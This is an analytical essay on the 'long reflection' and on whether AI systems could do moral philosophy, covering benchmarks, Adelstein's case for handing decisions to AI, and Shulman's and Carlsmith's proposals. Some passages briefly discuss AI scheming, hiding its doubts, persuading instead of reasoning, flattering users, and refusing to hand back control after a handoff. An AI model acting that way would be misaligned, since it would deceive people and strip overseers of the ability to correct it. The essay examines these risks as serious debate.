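Ord is optimistic because of about three thousand years of progress, often made by a tiny number of people who had the freedom to think. Nobody designed a formal structure for that progress, and he is wary of designing one now. He claims that if humanity removes the traps where it could get stuck and allows enough time, "we should get there". This assumes that whatever drove the earlier progress would still operate.

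Rivalry between states was probably one cause, because it gave dissenters somewhere to go. Locke fled to the Dutch Republic in 1683 and published his main works after his return. Montesquieu had the book in which he ridiculed the excuses for slavery printed anonymously in Geneva. Under a single world authority, dissenters would have no other state to flee to or publish in. A treaty that restricted only AI and space settlement could leave separate states in place, which is another argument for Ord's narrow version.

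People can easily lose the freedom to dissent once their government has the power to forbid dangerous ideas as well as dangerous machines. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who formerly worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, lists free-speech activists and whistleblowers among the sources of moral progress because they keep societies in a state where such progress can happen. Dai answered that a lack of political activism isn't currently holding up moral progress. That may be true in 2026, but it would be less true in a world that had just given inspectors the power to shut down laboratories.

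Economic and scientific change also contributed to past progress, since wage labour made it easier to imagine a world without slavery, and advances in mathematics settled several of the oldest puzzles. Most of this change could continue if the ban stayed narrow. One commenter under *The Long (Self-)Correction* thinks technology explains nearly everything Dai finds mysterious about moral progress. The commenter argues that machines made decency easier and cameras made it rewarding, and that the change is mostly pretence, because people who say they oppose cruelty to animals still pay for it. This overstates the case, since the Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose from its abolition. But anyone who accepts even half of the argument should expect moral progress to slow if the economy does.

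### Official doctrine and capture

From 1313 until 1905, with interruptions, candidates for government office in China had to master the Confucian classics as the twelfth-century philosopher Zhu Xi had explained them. Scholars still did original work. Wang Yangming founded a rival school in the early sixteenth century, and in the seventeenth Yan Ruoqu showed that some chapters of one classic were forgeries, yet the examiners kept using those chapters. An early sign of an official doctrine is therefore a growing gap between what scholars have shown and what officials require people to repeat, which may appear long before anyone is imprisoned for dissent.

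Ord's refusal to create a formal structure is a reasonable safeguard, since a body that never announces results can't enforce them. An expiry date would help too, because supporters would have to win a new vote for each extension. But Hanson worries about a minority veto, and an expiry date would only change what the minority can block. If ending the period takes 80 percent of the vote, 21 percent can prolong it forever. Requiring 80 percent to extend it instead would let 21 percent end it before anyone is ready.

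Capture by one group would be a faster way for reflection to go wrong. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the process by which a short period of entrenchment turns into a longer one. Suppose a ruling group has an 80 percent chance of keeping power through each decade. Its chance of lasting three centuries is about 1 in 800. Now suppose a second group faces the same risk in its first decade, but each decade in power lets it halve its risk of losing power in the next, from 20 percent to 10, then 5, and so on. Its chance of never losing power is about 65 percent.

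A good process could build on itself in the same way. The post's hope is that a society wise enough to pause briefly and think a little harder might then see the value of a longer pause, and eventually give its largest decisions the reflection they deserve. But the same arithmetic applies to rulers extending their own terms.

Emergency powers that officials renew without a real contest would be an early warning of capture, especially if the same officials judge which technologies are too dangerous. The obvious safeguard is to divide these jobs among bodies that can remove one another's members. Ngo argues that the strong should aim to increase the power of the weak over their own lives, because a conqueror can plausibly claim to have improved people's welfare but will find it much harder to claim to have empowered them. Outsiders could use this as a test for capture. Parents and teachers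 sometimes have to fail it for a while, so it can't be the only test, but a government that promises to return power later should have to say when it will do so.

### Status, persuasion and collapse

People can also reward the wrong arguments even in a free and peaceful period. Dai says people on the online forum LessWrong gain status by pointing out that others haven't been careful or sceptical enough. Dai feels lucky to have found the forum and calls it the "One True Form of Moral Progress". But members of other groups feel just as lucky, so outsiders have no reason to accept Dai's judgment on trust.

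Competition for status is distorting a community's inquiry if readers can predict which arguments will succeed from who makes them, or if nobody loses standing for having been wrong. Anonymous publication and prizes for refuting one's own side would help a little. Abolishing the competition would be risky, as Dai accepts, because concern for status does much to sustain ordinary morality. A commenter added that institutions survive partly because people defer to them regardless of the quality of their work, and that a society that treated this deference as a mistake and ended it might see its institutions fall apart.

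Mass persuasion is more dangerous because it can change many minds at once. The clever arguers Dai fears may be AI systems, which could slow philosophy down. Flattering chatbots already persuade some users that their own bad ideas are good, and a ban on superintelligence would leave these systems in use.

One commenter on Dai's proposal illustrated the problem by imagining that you spend a century looking for the prime factors of a number more than 600 digits long and find 2 and 7. A stranger suggests another factor, and you confirm it by division. Then the stranger hypnotises you into being certain that the number is 2 × 2. Anyone could expose this error by multiplying, but nobody has an equivalent check for a moral conviction. Another participant objected that a factorisation is right or wrong however people arrive at it, while a person's values may simply be whatever their chosen way of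 reflecting produces. If so, the danger is worse, because no independent fact could reveal the manipulation.

The best available sign that reflection is going wrong might be a rapid shift among groups that started far apart but share a source of information, especially if the converts can't state the strongest objection to their new view. Long delays between a change of opinion and any action on it would give people time to recover. It would also help if some communities relied on different sources, as a control group. A more drastic suggestion in the same discussion was to forbid conclusions that humanity as of 2026 would hate. Its proposer admitted that past civilisations would have used this rule to keep wives obedient to their husbands.

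Finally, the pause could break down. For a pause to have even odds of lasting thirty years, the chance of collapse each year can be at most about 1 in 44. For 10,000 years, it can be at most about 1 in 14,400. Few governments have lasted even three centuries. One participant in the Hanson discussion doubted that people could delay any technology with strong short-term or selfish benefits, and asked whether anyone would accept a ban lasting thousands of years on treatments that extend life beyond 120. He thought delay was more feasible for expensive projects that do little for individuals. By that reasoning, a ban on settling distant galaxies might hold, but a ban on superintelligence, which might cure diseases, would face constant pressure to lift it.

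Requests for exemptions, secret projects and stockpiles of computer chips would show that the ban was giving way under the strain. Ord's narrower tools would be a partial safeguard because they would give people some of AI's benefits. Publishing the conditions for ending the ban would also give impatient governments a reason to meet them instead of cheating. But supporters may weaken a pause before it begins. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant thought a pause might do ten times as much good if it came when AI could help with the work, but conceded that arguing over the date might make any pause less likely.

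Ord's plan assumes that humanity can finish securing itself before it starts reflecting. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* records an objection, credited partly to Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, that the two stages can't be separated because some of the steps that make humanity safe are decisions people were supposed to postpone. Dai instead thinks humanity can be secure only once the correction has largely finished, since until then people might lock in a mistake or stop early out of overconfidence. Ord prefers to deal with current dangers first, and expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. The Chinese examinations developed slowly and people noticed their faults, but the system still lasted almost six hundred years.

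### Dai's doubts and Ngo's challenge

Dai's list of human flaws includes the lack of a workable moral framework, weakness at philosophy and long-term strategy, and a failure to notice either weakness. One of his examples is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 and whose founder claimed to be earning money to do good. The other is the early Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which spent years planning to build the first human-level AI itself and make it safe. Dai says he warned at the time that this plan would probably backfire, and he thinks it helped inspire today's race between AI companies.

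A commenter objected that FTX looked like fraud and bad incentives and had little to do with philosophy. That seems right, and it makes the record harder to use as evidence, because people rarely fail from bad reasoning alone. Ord said he wasn't sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" a meaningful claim. Nobody has a standard for how quickly a competent species would have solved the problem of free will. Dai's hope for the long correction rests on people having "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress anyway, so the plan depends on a process Dai distrusts and cannot explain.

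Ngo asked for historical cases, and Dai cited social Darwinism and the naturalistic fallacy. Ngo suspected that Dai was defending a modest claim, that careful thinking had served Dai well, while asserting a much bolder one, that careful thinking is what the world most needs. He added that academic philosophers are often worse guides than ordinary intuition, partly because of who chooses each specialism.

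Dai's most developed example of harm is Sun Yat-sen's attempt to turn China from a monarchy into a republic almost overnight. The argument, which Dai had an AI model write out, is that Enlightenment thinkers treated rights as natural and self-evident, so Chinese revolutionaries underestimated the courts, laws and habits needed to protect rights in practice. More careful thinkers might have reformed the old dynasty gradually or worked with strongmen such as Yuan Shikai. But Yuan became president, and in 1915 he declared himself emperor, so the gradual route might have ended badly too. The case shows how hard it is to credit or blame philosophy for a political outcome.

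In another exchange, Ngo asked what had gone right in the world and how philosophical skill had contributed. Dai found it "pretty hard to think of really good examples", which he attributed to people being very bad at philosophy. The examples he gave included the game theory of nuclear deterrence, economists' influence on property rights and the regulation of monopolies, and analytic philosophers' work in asking important questions and setting out plausible answers.

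Ngo accepted economics as the most solid example. He doubted that game theory had made nuclear war less likely, because John von Neumann, one of its founders, had been very aggressive towards the Soviet Union and, as far as Ngo could recall, the Soviets had not really had the theory. He thought philosophers' clearest successes came when they turned a question into mathematics or science, as with probability. He also concluded from Dai's explanation that if people are very bad at philosophy, they should look for solutions that need as little of it as possible.

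Dai's best reply is that simple virtues and rules of thumb worked when the world changed slowly and people could learn from mistakes, but a fast-changing world requires good strategy on the first attempt. This is a strong argument for slowing AI but a weaker one for spending the extra time on philosophy, because a successful pause would restore some of the slow conditions in which Ngo's methods work.

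Ngo and Dai also disagree about what the record could show. Ngo thinks it plausible that LessWrong members' work on AI risk has done more harm than good, partly by drawing ambitious people into building AI. Dai finds this plausible too, but blames too little care and competition for status. If every harmful result is treated as a lapse in care, no history can count against careful thinking. Dai would need to say in advance which groups are careful enough, and then accept their failures as evidence against it.

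### No agreement even with time

A long reflection might avoid all of these failures and still not produce agreement. MacAskill said in 2018 that if there is a correct moral view, he would hope that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it, and that if they didn't, he would doubt that there was one. He is now more pessimistic. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that it is unlikely that most people would reach the right moral view and also want to do what is good because it is good. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, and they expect it to fail even in reasonably good conditions, where nothing prevents people from acting on what they learn.

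They consider two reasons for optimism, present moral agreement and past moral progress, and reject both. Present agreement is indeed weak evidence, because people with different ultimate aims all want health, peace and wealth as means to them. For example, a believer who wants a universe full of worship and a hedonist who wants one full of pleasure can vote for the same hospital today. This agreement could disappear once people were rich enough to pursue their ultimate aims directly.

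More time for reflection helps only if it brings people closer to agreement. If moral realism is false, it may not. Even if realism is true, two people may both discover what is good and one of them may not care. The order in which people learn things could also matter, since someone who reads world history before Western philosophy may judge the philosophy differently. Moorhouse, answering questions in the forum thread, described a division between people who want a future that stays recognisably human and people who want successors very different from us, with values of their own. Both groups want to avoid catastrophe, but more debate might only make them clearer about how deeply they disagree.

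The Forethought essay opens by warning against despair. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. A great future might not even require everyone to aim for it, because a minority with the right values could bargain for it. MacAskill suggested something similar in 2018, imagining roughly ten trillion galaxies divided among ten billion people, so that each person could receive a thousand galaxies and trade from there.

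Suppose that ten groups own ten galaxies each. One group has the right values and regards every additional galaxy as equally important. The other nine each care only about one galaxy near home, and would sell the rest for something they like better. Trade would let the first group use 91 galaxies well instead of 10. But if the other groups have ambitious plans of their own for every galaxy, they will have little reason to sell, and the number used well will stay close to 10.

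Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that threats could cancel these gains or do worse. If one of the nine owners refuses to sell and fills its nine spare galaxies with suffering, the first group gets 82 good galaxies instead of 91, and the nine terrible ones count against that total. The owner might make that threat just to raise the price. A compromise therefore needs someone to enforce contracts and punish extortion across enormous distances, and Hanson fears an authority with that much power.

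According to a passage that Dai quotes, MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it might be. He revised this to nearly 10 percent after meeting some of these arguments, and then to between 5 and 10 percent. Moorhouse points out that a future worth a small fraction of the best could still be far better than the present. One reader suggested that people should therefore stop aiming for a perfect future they will probably miss, and work on making society better at moving away from bad conditions. A long reflection with that purpose would need much less agreement, though it would still have to prevent any one group from becoming strong enough to dictate to the rest.

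## Comparing human inquiry with inquiry led by AI

A long period of human reflection could fail in many ways, but that counts against it only if some other way of answering the same questions would do better. Someone who thinks poorly of the human record can still prefer people to AI systems that have almost no record. It is also possible to admire the human record and expect AI to improve on it.

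The main options differ in who produces the arguments, who judges them and who makes the decisions.

| Option | Produces arguments | Judges arguments | Makes the big decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | People | People | People |
| Humans using AI | AI systems and people | People | People |
| Handoff | AI systems | AI systems, once people have tested them | AI systems |

"Humans using AI" covers a wide range of cases. A philosopher who asks a chatbot for objections to a draft is using AI, and so is a president who acts on AI advice that no person can understand. The president still signs the decision, but human judgment adds so little that this differs from handing the decision to AI mostly in form.

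### Dai's case for people

Dai is fairly confident that some people can reason successfully about philosophy, because they seem to have done so, and he thinks nobody knows whether AI can. But AI systems have been able to write a passable essay for only about four years, so their lack of a record is weak evidence about what they can do, though it is a better reason not to rely on them yet.

A researcher who studies AI designs modelled on the human brain gave Dai a more direct reply. The researcher argued that people do ethics by combining reasoning with social and moral instincts. If that combination can lead anywhere good in people, it can do so in a machine that has both, and designers might even reduce the machine's craving for status. Dai answered that people and AI systems might both conclude, after long reflection, that they should be selfish at heart and cooperate only with the strong.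 The AI systems would then cooperate with one another and leave people out. He also expects developers to skip the hard work of learning how people invented philosophy and to assume that a brain-like machine will pick it up. The researcher doubts that today's language models will get far beyond the philosophy in their human-written training data, so this defence of brain-like AI applies only to future designs.

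Dai also thinks that people have a higher ratio of philosophical to technical competence than current AI systems do. The ratio matters because new technology determines how soon people need answers to philosophical questions. If AI speeds up technical work more than philosophy, it could improve philosophy and still leave people less prepared. Suppose it speeds up technical work tenfold and philosophical work threefold. After ten years, people would have technology that would otherwise have taken a century, but only thirty years' worth of new philosophy to guide its use. Without AI, they would have had a century of philosophy by the time they reached the same technology.

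Dai concedes that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because experiments take time however fast scientists think, while philosophy needs little except thought. Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, covers whether AI's wisdom must lag behind its skill in coding, mathematics and science. He has long expected a lag, because training works best with huge amounts of data or with feedback that is fast and easy to get, and philosophy offers neither.

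His remaining worry is that AI will learn to persuade instead of reasoning well, because training that relies on human judgment rewards whatever people approve of. Human philosophers have the same incentive, since they have to convince referees. But a philosopher gets perhaps a few hundred referee reports in a career, while a training run can score millions of answers and adjust the system after each batch. Training is therefore much more likely to produce answers that exploit weaknesses in readers' judgment.

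None of this makes the human alternative look strong. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai admits that he isn't making much progress on metaphilosophy by himself and asks why virtually nobody else is interested in it. People may have the better record, but few are working on the problem he thinks matters most.

### Proofs and research tasks

In mathematics, the comparison between human and AI-led inquiry has changed very quickly. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One day after the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of proofs, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). People could therefore know the result is true without trusting Claude's judgment.

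Philosophers don't seem to have accepted any philosophical result by an AI system in this way. That is partly because philosophy has no equivalent of Lean, so we can't judge from the contrast how good AI is at philosophy. But it does support Dai's view about the ratio, since AI's technical skill has grown enormously and its philosophical skill is hard even to measure.

AI does less well at work that requires choosing what is worth saying. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, Epoch found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Philosophy depends heavily on choosing what is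 worth saying, so these weaknesses probably matter more there than in proving a theorem, where the target is fixed in advance.

### Blind tests and expert ratings

Early tests measured whether readers could tell a machine's philosophy from a person's. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how researchers use language models, reports that trained experts could distinguish GPT-3's texts from those of professional philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, but less reliably than expected. In the best-known test, experts on Dennett picked his real answer from a set of five about half the time, compared with the one in five expected from guessing. This measures how well the model imitates Dennett's style, though, and a good imitation can still contain a bad argument.

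In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked readers to judge the quality of answers written by philosophers and by AI. The readers were sixteen philosophy students and scholars, all fluent in Chinese, who joined the study in 2023, though a few later dropped out. Each year they wrote questions that they thought would best separate humans from AI. Eleven philosophers with doctorates each answered one question drawn at random, and a language model answered every question. The readers then scored the anonymous answers from 1 to 5 on a scale they had designed together.

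| Year | Model | AI average | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the AI answers scored higher on all six qualities on the scale. The gap was widest for coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and narrowest for originality (3.8 against 3.6). In interviews, the same readers insisted that originality was beyond AI. One complained that AI always works within a given framework and never questions it.

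The readers may have been prejudiced, or their scale may have missed what they cared about, and the results don't show which. The study was also small, most of the readers were students or independent scholars, and the philosophers had no choice of question. Meng and colleagues describe their statistical analysis as still under way. The ratings are decent evidence that AI can write a better short answer on an assigned topic than a professor does, but not that the answers are true.

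Judging arguments is a separate skill from writing them, and it matters more for anyone who plans to rely on AI. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of short position texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Human experts scored how central, strong, correct and clear each critique was, and gave it an overall mark between 0 and 1. Models are tested on whether they rank critiques of the same text in the same order as the experts, with a larger penalty for swapping two that the experts scored far apart.

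AI became much better at this task in about eighteen months. Random scores earn an average penalty of 0.173, while Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, had 0.148 and GPT-5, from August 2025, had 0.080. Since random scores put about half of the pairs in the wrong order, GPT-5's result is equivalent to putting roughly 23 percent in the wrong order, with large mistakes counted more heavily. But one person, Emery Cooper, supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so a good score largely means agreeing with her. Cooper and colleagues also warn that a model might do well by noticing style, because most of the AI-written critiques are weak and the long ones written by the team are nearly always strong.

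One example shows how a model can fail. The position text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection, because the premise only reports what she believes. The problem is the second premise, which covers her moral beliefs too. Three experts gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its precision.

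Newer tests have not yet closed the gap. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) introduces a benchmark built on 220 American court opinions. Three experts in the philosophy of law answered fourteen questions about each opinion, giving 9,240 labels. A model's score will show whether it recognises the theory of law behind a judge's reasoning, but not whether it can tell which theory is right. The *AI Philosophy Competition* comes closer to testing that. It invited essays written mostly by AI with light human guidance, which a panel including Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the results are due at the end of January 2027.

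Some philosophers would give AI's work less weight even if it read well. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that because nobody has time to check everything, readers need evidence that an article is worth their attention. They have some if a respected colleague chose every word or a strict journal accepted it, and less if the colleague merely approved what a chatbot produced. This argument relies on track record, so it would weaken if AI systems built up a good one. A commenter on Leiter Reports (2026) suggested that philosophers may gain something by working their way to an understanding, and that this may outweigh the efficiency of using AI. That is a good reason for philosophers to keep doing philosophy, but it doesn't help a government that has to decide whether an AI system can suffer.

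### Adelstein's case for handoff

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argued for handoff in June 2026 while he was a visiting scholar at Forethought. Handoff means giving AI systems the authority to make most high-stakes decisions. He argues that AI could be more virtuous than people because its designers can aim at virtue, whereas people evolved without that aim. He also thinks AI will be far more intelligent, and quick enough to make decisions that can't wait for a human committee.

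He wants to hand off only to AI systems that reflect on moral questions and change their values when they meet a good argument. He compares a future that follows the right values, one that follows a compromise among reasonable moral theories, and one that, like the present, follows no particular moral plan. He imagines the compromise as a parliament of theories, in which a theory that values total welfare would get half the seats if half of all people would accept it after careful reflection. He guesses that the compromise is worth less than 10 percent of the best future, and that the unplanned future, which he expects if people stay in charge, is worth less than 10 percent of the compromise, or less than 1 percent of the best. These guesses depend on moral views according to which a small mistake in the goal loses nearly all the possible value.

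Adelstein sets six conditions for a handoff to AI. There must be strong evidence that the AI systems aren't secretly scheming, and they must show real aptitude for philosophy. They must be willing to revise their values, but their preferences must be stable and change only for good reasons. They must be vastly more intelligent than people. Before the handoff, they must do well in low-stakes roles such as running a company, and there must then be a period in which people make the big decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

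An alternative is for people to consult AI but make the decisions themselves. Adelstein replies that giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, long the world's best chess player, wouldn't improve his play. But ethics has nothing like the result of a chess game to show who did better. Adelstein's better argument is that people often ignore moral advice even when they believe it. The history of abolition supports him, since most of the delay came after somebody had found a good argument against slavery, and better advice would have done little to shorten it.

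Two of his conditions may also conflict. Dai points out that nobody knows what values ultimately are, so a philosophically competent AI system should be uncertain whether serving people is right. Training it to be loyal could then suppress its philosophical reasoning or teach it to hide its doubts. One reply was that developers could have one system do philosophical research without goals of its own while others simply follow instructions. That might work for advice, but it is harder in a handoff, because Adelstein wants the AI systems in charge to hold some moral views that people reject. People would then have to tell whether such a view was a moral insight or a sign that something had gone wrong.

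He would make an early handoff reversible through a legal process that lets people take back control. But AI systems that ran the legal system could refuse, so this safeguard works only if they are already trustworthy. Suppose people with AI advice have a 30 percent chance of a good future, while handoff gives a 60 percent chance if the AI systems are as trustworthy as they seem and no chance if they aren't. Handoff is then the better choice only if we are more than 50 percent sure that they are. Further testing would be worth a long delay if we could learn from it whether they are.

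### Letting each generation grade the next

In his follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein gives a "maybe 60%" chance that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. He gives no date, and this is not an estimate of the chance that a handoff would go well. He also thinks AI that misses the right answers would probably still get closer to them than people do. He rates current systems above most undergraduates and below doctoral students.

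In one of his plans, human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the philosophers agreed with the conclusions, and developers would use the grades to improve the systems. The improved systems would grade the next generation, and so on. The plan rests on the observation that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. For example, many people can see that Parfit was a great philosopher, though very few could have written his books.

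The observation holds over short distances, but it may not hold at every step. One participant in a discussion of Dai's work noted that checking whether a chess move is the best one is as hard as finding the best move, because both require considering every reply. Checking a philosophical argument may be similarly hard, since its worth depends on whether it survives objections nobody has thought of yet. Another participant objected that people can verify nearly all their existing knowledge far more easily than they acquired it, but this may be because people don't call something knowledge unless they can verify it.

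Small errors would also add up. If each round has a 95 percent chance of rewarding a real improvement rather than an apparent one, and later rounds never catch the mistakes, the chance that every round rewarded a real improvement falls below one half after fourteen rounds. Epoch AI reports that the models it tested preferred their own work to better work, a fault that would make them unreliable graders.

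Fin Moorhouse raised similar doubts in an interview with Adelstein. Forethought's summary lists his scepticism that repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to, the question of whether anyone could tell that an AI system was superhuman at philosophy, and the possibility that people would select against moral conclusions that strike them as weird and so lock in something mediocre. That last worry has some force, since a panel of fourth-century bishops grading moral reasoning might well have marked Gregory down for his sermon against slavery. Adelstein's rule of grading the reasoning is meant to prevent this, but he allows that a sufficiently wrong conclusion is evidence of bad reasoning, which the bishops could have used to justify a low grade.

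Philosophers disagree about what good reasoning looks like. A critic of Dai's programme imagined an AI system that answers in the style of Jacques Derrida, a French philosopher known for dense, allusive prose. Most English-speaking philosophers would call the result bad philosophy, and some of Derrida's admirers would say the same of a plain answer about evidence and logic. Whoever chose the first people to grade the AI's answers would settle this dispute without arguing for either side.

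### Shulman's plan

Adelstein thinks the most promising plan may be one from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI. Developers would build several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or general rules for forming beliefs. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, another might trust general principles, and a third might value simplicity above fit with the data. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put the uncheckable questions to whichever system did best. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Shulman said we shouldn't doubt that AI could make very good science and forecasting feasible.

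The plan assumes that methods which do well on checkable questions also do well on philosophical ones, and its benefit depends on how strong that correlation is. If a hundred methods have scores that follow a bell curve on each kind of question, the best on checkable questions will typically lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.8, its expected score on philosophy is two standard deviations above the average, ahead of about 98 percent of the others. With a correlation of 0.2, it is half a standard deviation above, ahead of about 69 percent. With no correlation, the test is no better than choosing a method at random. We can't measure the correlation directly because we have no way to score the philosophical answers.

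Adelstein concedes that good reasoning may differ between the two domains, and that in ethics the right answer may depend on having the right starting intuitions. One reader of Forethought's newsletter was sympathetic to the same objection. Adelstein replies that if this plan can't give us assurance, it's hard to see what could. That may be true, but it supports the plan only if we have to hand the questions to AI.

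The experimental evidence on carry-over is mixed at best. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. With thinking, the models judged philosophical critiques better in six pairs, worse in three and equally well in one, but every difference was smaller than the margin of error. Their best guess is that developers train this mode mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and that the benefit doesn't extend to conceptual questions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may do better.

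*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison. The researchers trained models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. They varied the tasks and whether the reward came from a program that checks answers or a second AI model that scores them. Models that practised on open-ended requests and were scored by the second model gained nearly as much in mathematics as models that practised on mathematics. But when the reward came from the checking program, gains on open-ended tasks levelled off whatever the models practised on.

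Shulman's plan depends on transfer in the direction that worked badly in the experiment, but this evidence is indirect. The experiment used short answers from models without a thinking mode, and AI judges scored the open-ended work, so a higher score meant the work was closer to the judges' taste. The plan also selects among reasoning methods, so it doesn't need training on one skill to improve another.

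Some of the skills that Shulman's plan selects for should carry over to philosophy. A system that notices when a word changes its meaning halfway through a proof ought to notice the same shift in an argument about free will, and forecasting would expose overconfident systems. But two systems could reason equally well and differ only over population ethics, with one trusting the principle that more total wellbeing is always better and the other trusting its dislike of the repugnant conclusion. They could prove the same theorems and make the same forecasts, so no checkable test would separate them. The plan could therefore remove careless reasoners without choosing between careful ones who start from different premises, and careful human philosophers still disagree over premises.

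### Does philosophy need a special ability?

The case that AI's abilities in mathematics and science will carry over to philosophy would be stronger if philosophy were itself a science. Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, holds that it is, though not a natural science. He thinks philosophy seeks knowledge through the gradual work of thousands of researchers, and that its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than theirs differ from one another. If he is right, AI would acquire the abilities philosophy needs by learning mathematics and science, and its progress in philosophy should roughly keep pace with its progress in those fields.

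Dai answers that people understand scientific reasoning far better than philosophical reasoning. Scientific reasoning even has an idealised formal model, Solomonoff induction, which covers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. He challenges anyone who thinks philosophy is a science to produce something similar for philosophy. Another participant in the discussion argued that an AI system that decided two plus two make five would soon fail at everything it tried, but nothing would correct one that adopted a false moral creed, as plenty of human movements have done.

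This seems right, and it makes the classification of philosophy less important. Even if Williamson is correct that philosophers and physicists use the same mental abilities, those abilities would be harder to train without feedback. Adelstein offers a better reason for optimism. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for solving philosophical puzzles, yet it produced a general intelligence that can solve some of them. He infers that AI may also acquire philosophical skill as a by-product. This argument depends on how much people have solved, so anyone who doubts the human record has to give it less weight.

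### Reasoning as people would on reflection

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, has a different aim from Adelstein. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he wants AI to be good at the sort of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He says philosophers extend concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones, and AI systems will have to do this constantly because people will use them in situations that their training didn't cover. One of his examples is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our moral practice to that case, but people still want the extension to be their own.

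Carlsmith separates the capability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects AI to gain the capability by default, since a superintelligent system would know how people reason. Getting the system to reason that way when it matters is harder, especially in ethics, where people can watch moral opinion change and settle but can't tell from experience whether it has settled on the right answer.

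His example of an urgent case is manipulation. A very capable system could influence people in ways that nobody has a word for yet, and people who are already being influenced are badly placed to judge whether that influence is acceptable. The system would have to extend the concept of manipulation the way those people would want, including to cases they can't understand. He doesn't think most of philosophy is this urgent. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time and carry on, and he sees no need to solve consciousness or ethics before building advanced AI. He would first build systems that follow instructions and don't go rogue, and then use them to work on the harder questions.

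This is a modest form of humans using AI, and it avoids relying entirely on one theory of ethics. But people differ in how they would extend their concepts, so "human-like" leaves open whose reflection counts, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Dai also argues that if moral realism is true, what matters is the ability to find moral truths and be moved by them, and loyalty to human habits of thought could interfere with this. Because Carlsmith's approach copies human reflection, its results can only be as good as that reflection turns out to be.

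### What AI inherits from the human record

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so much of their philosophy comes from the human record. Their training text includes Gettier's counterexample, Turing's account of the clerk and both sides of nearly every old dispute. In reply to the worry that AI systems without feelings couldn't grasp that pain is bad, Adelstein argues that they can learn this judgment from human writing, as current models seem to have done.

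They can pick up mistakes in the same way. Cooper and colleagues note that the training text presumably contains both good and bad reasoning, and that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, an essential philosophical skill. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad apply to AI the sceptical argument from evolution that Huemer tried to answer. If evolution did distort our moral beliefs, a system that learns our values faithfully learns the distortions too. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary approach" to alignment and suggest ways to develop and test one.

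One of Adelstein's checks is that he would trust AI systems where several of them, built differently, reach the same answer. This check is weaker for models that learned from largely the same books. They might agree without having reached the answer independently, just as the fifty countries that abolished slavery did not make that decision independently.

Still, AI might avoid some errors that people couldn't. Aristotle's way of life and Locke's investments depended on slavery, which gave them reasons not to examine it closely. A language model has no such stake in it. It also draws on a forgotten pamphlet by Poullain that his contemporaries ignored. However, AI companies have their own interests, including making systems that please customers. Dai has wondered how Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, answers Musk's questions about philosophy.

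Researchers could test which inheritance is stronger by training a model only on texts from before 1700. They could then ask it whether one person may own another, and how to divide the stakes in an interrupted game of chance that Pascal never discussed. If it divided the stakes correctly but defended slavery, its skill on checkable questions would have failed to carry over to the moral question whose answer we are surest of. If it condemned slavery, the researchers would still have to find out whether it had reasoned its way there or had merely given more weight to Gregory than to Aristotle.
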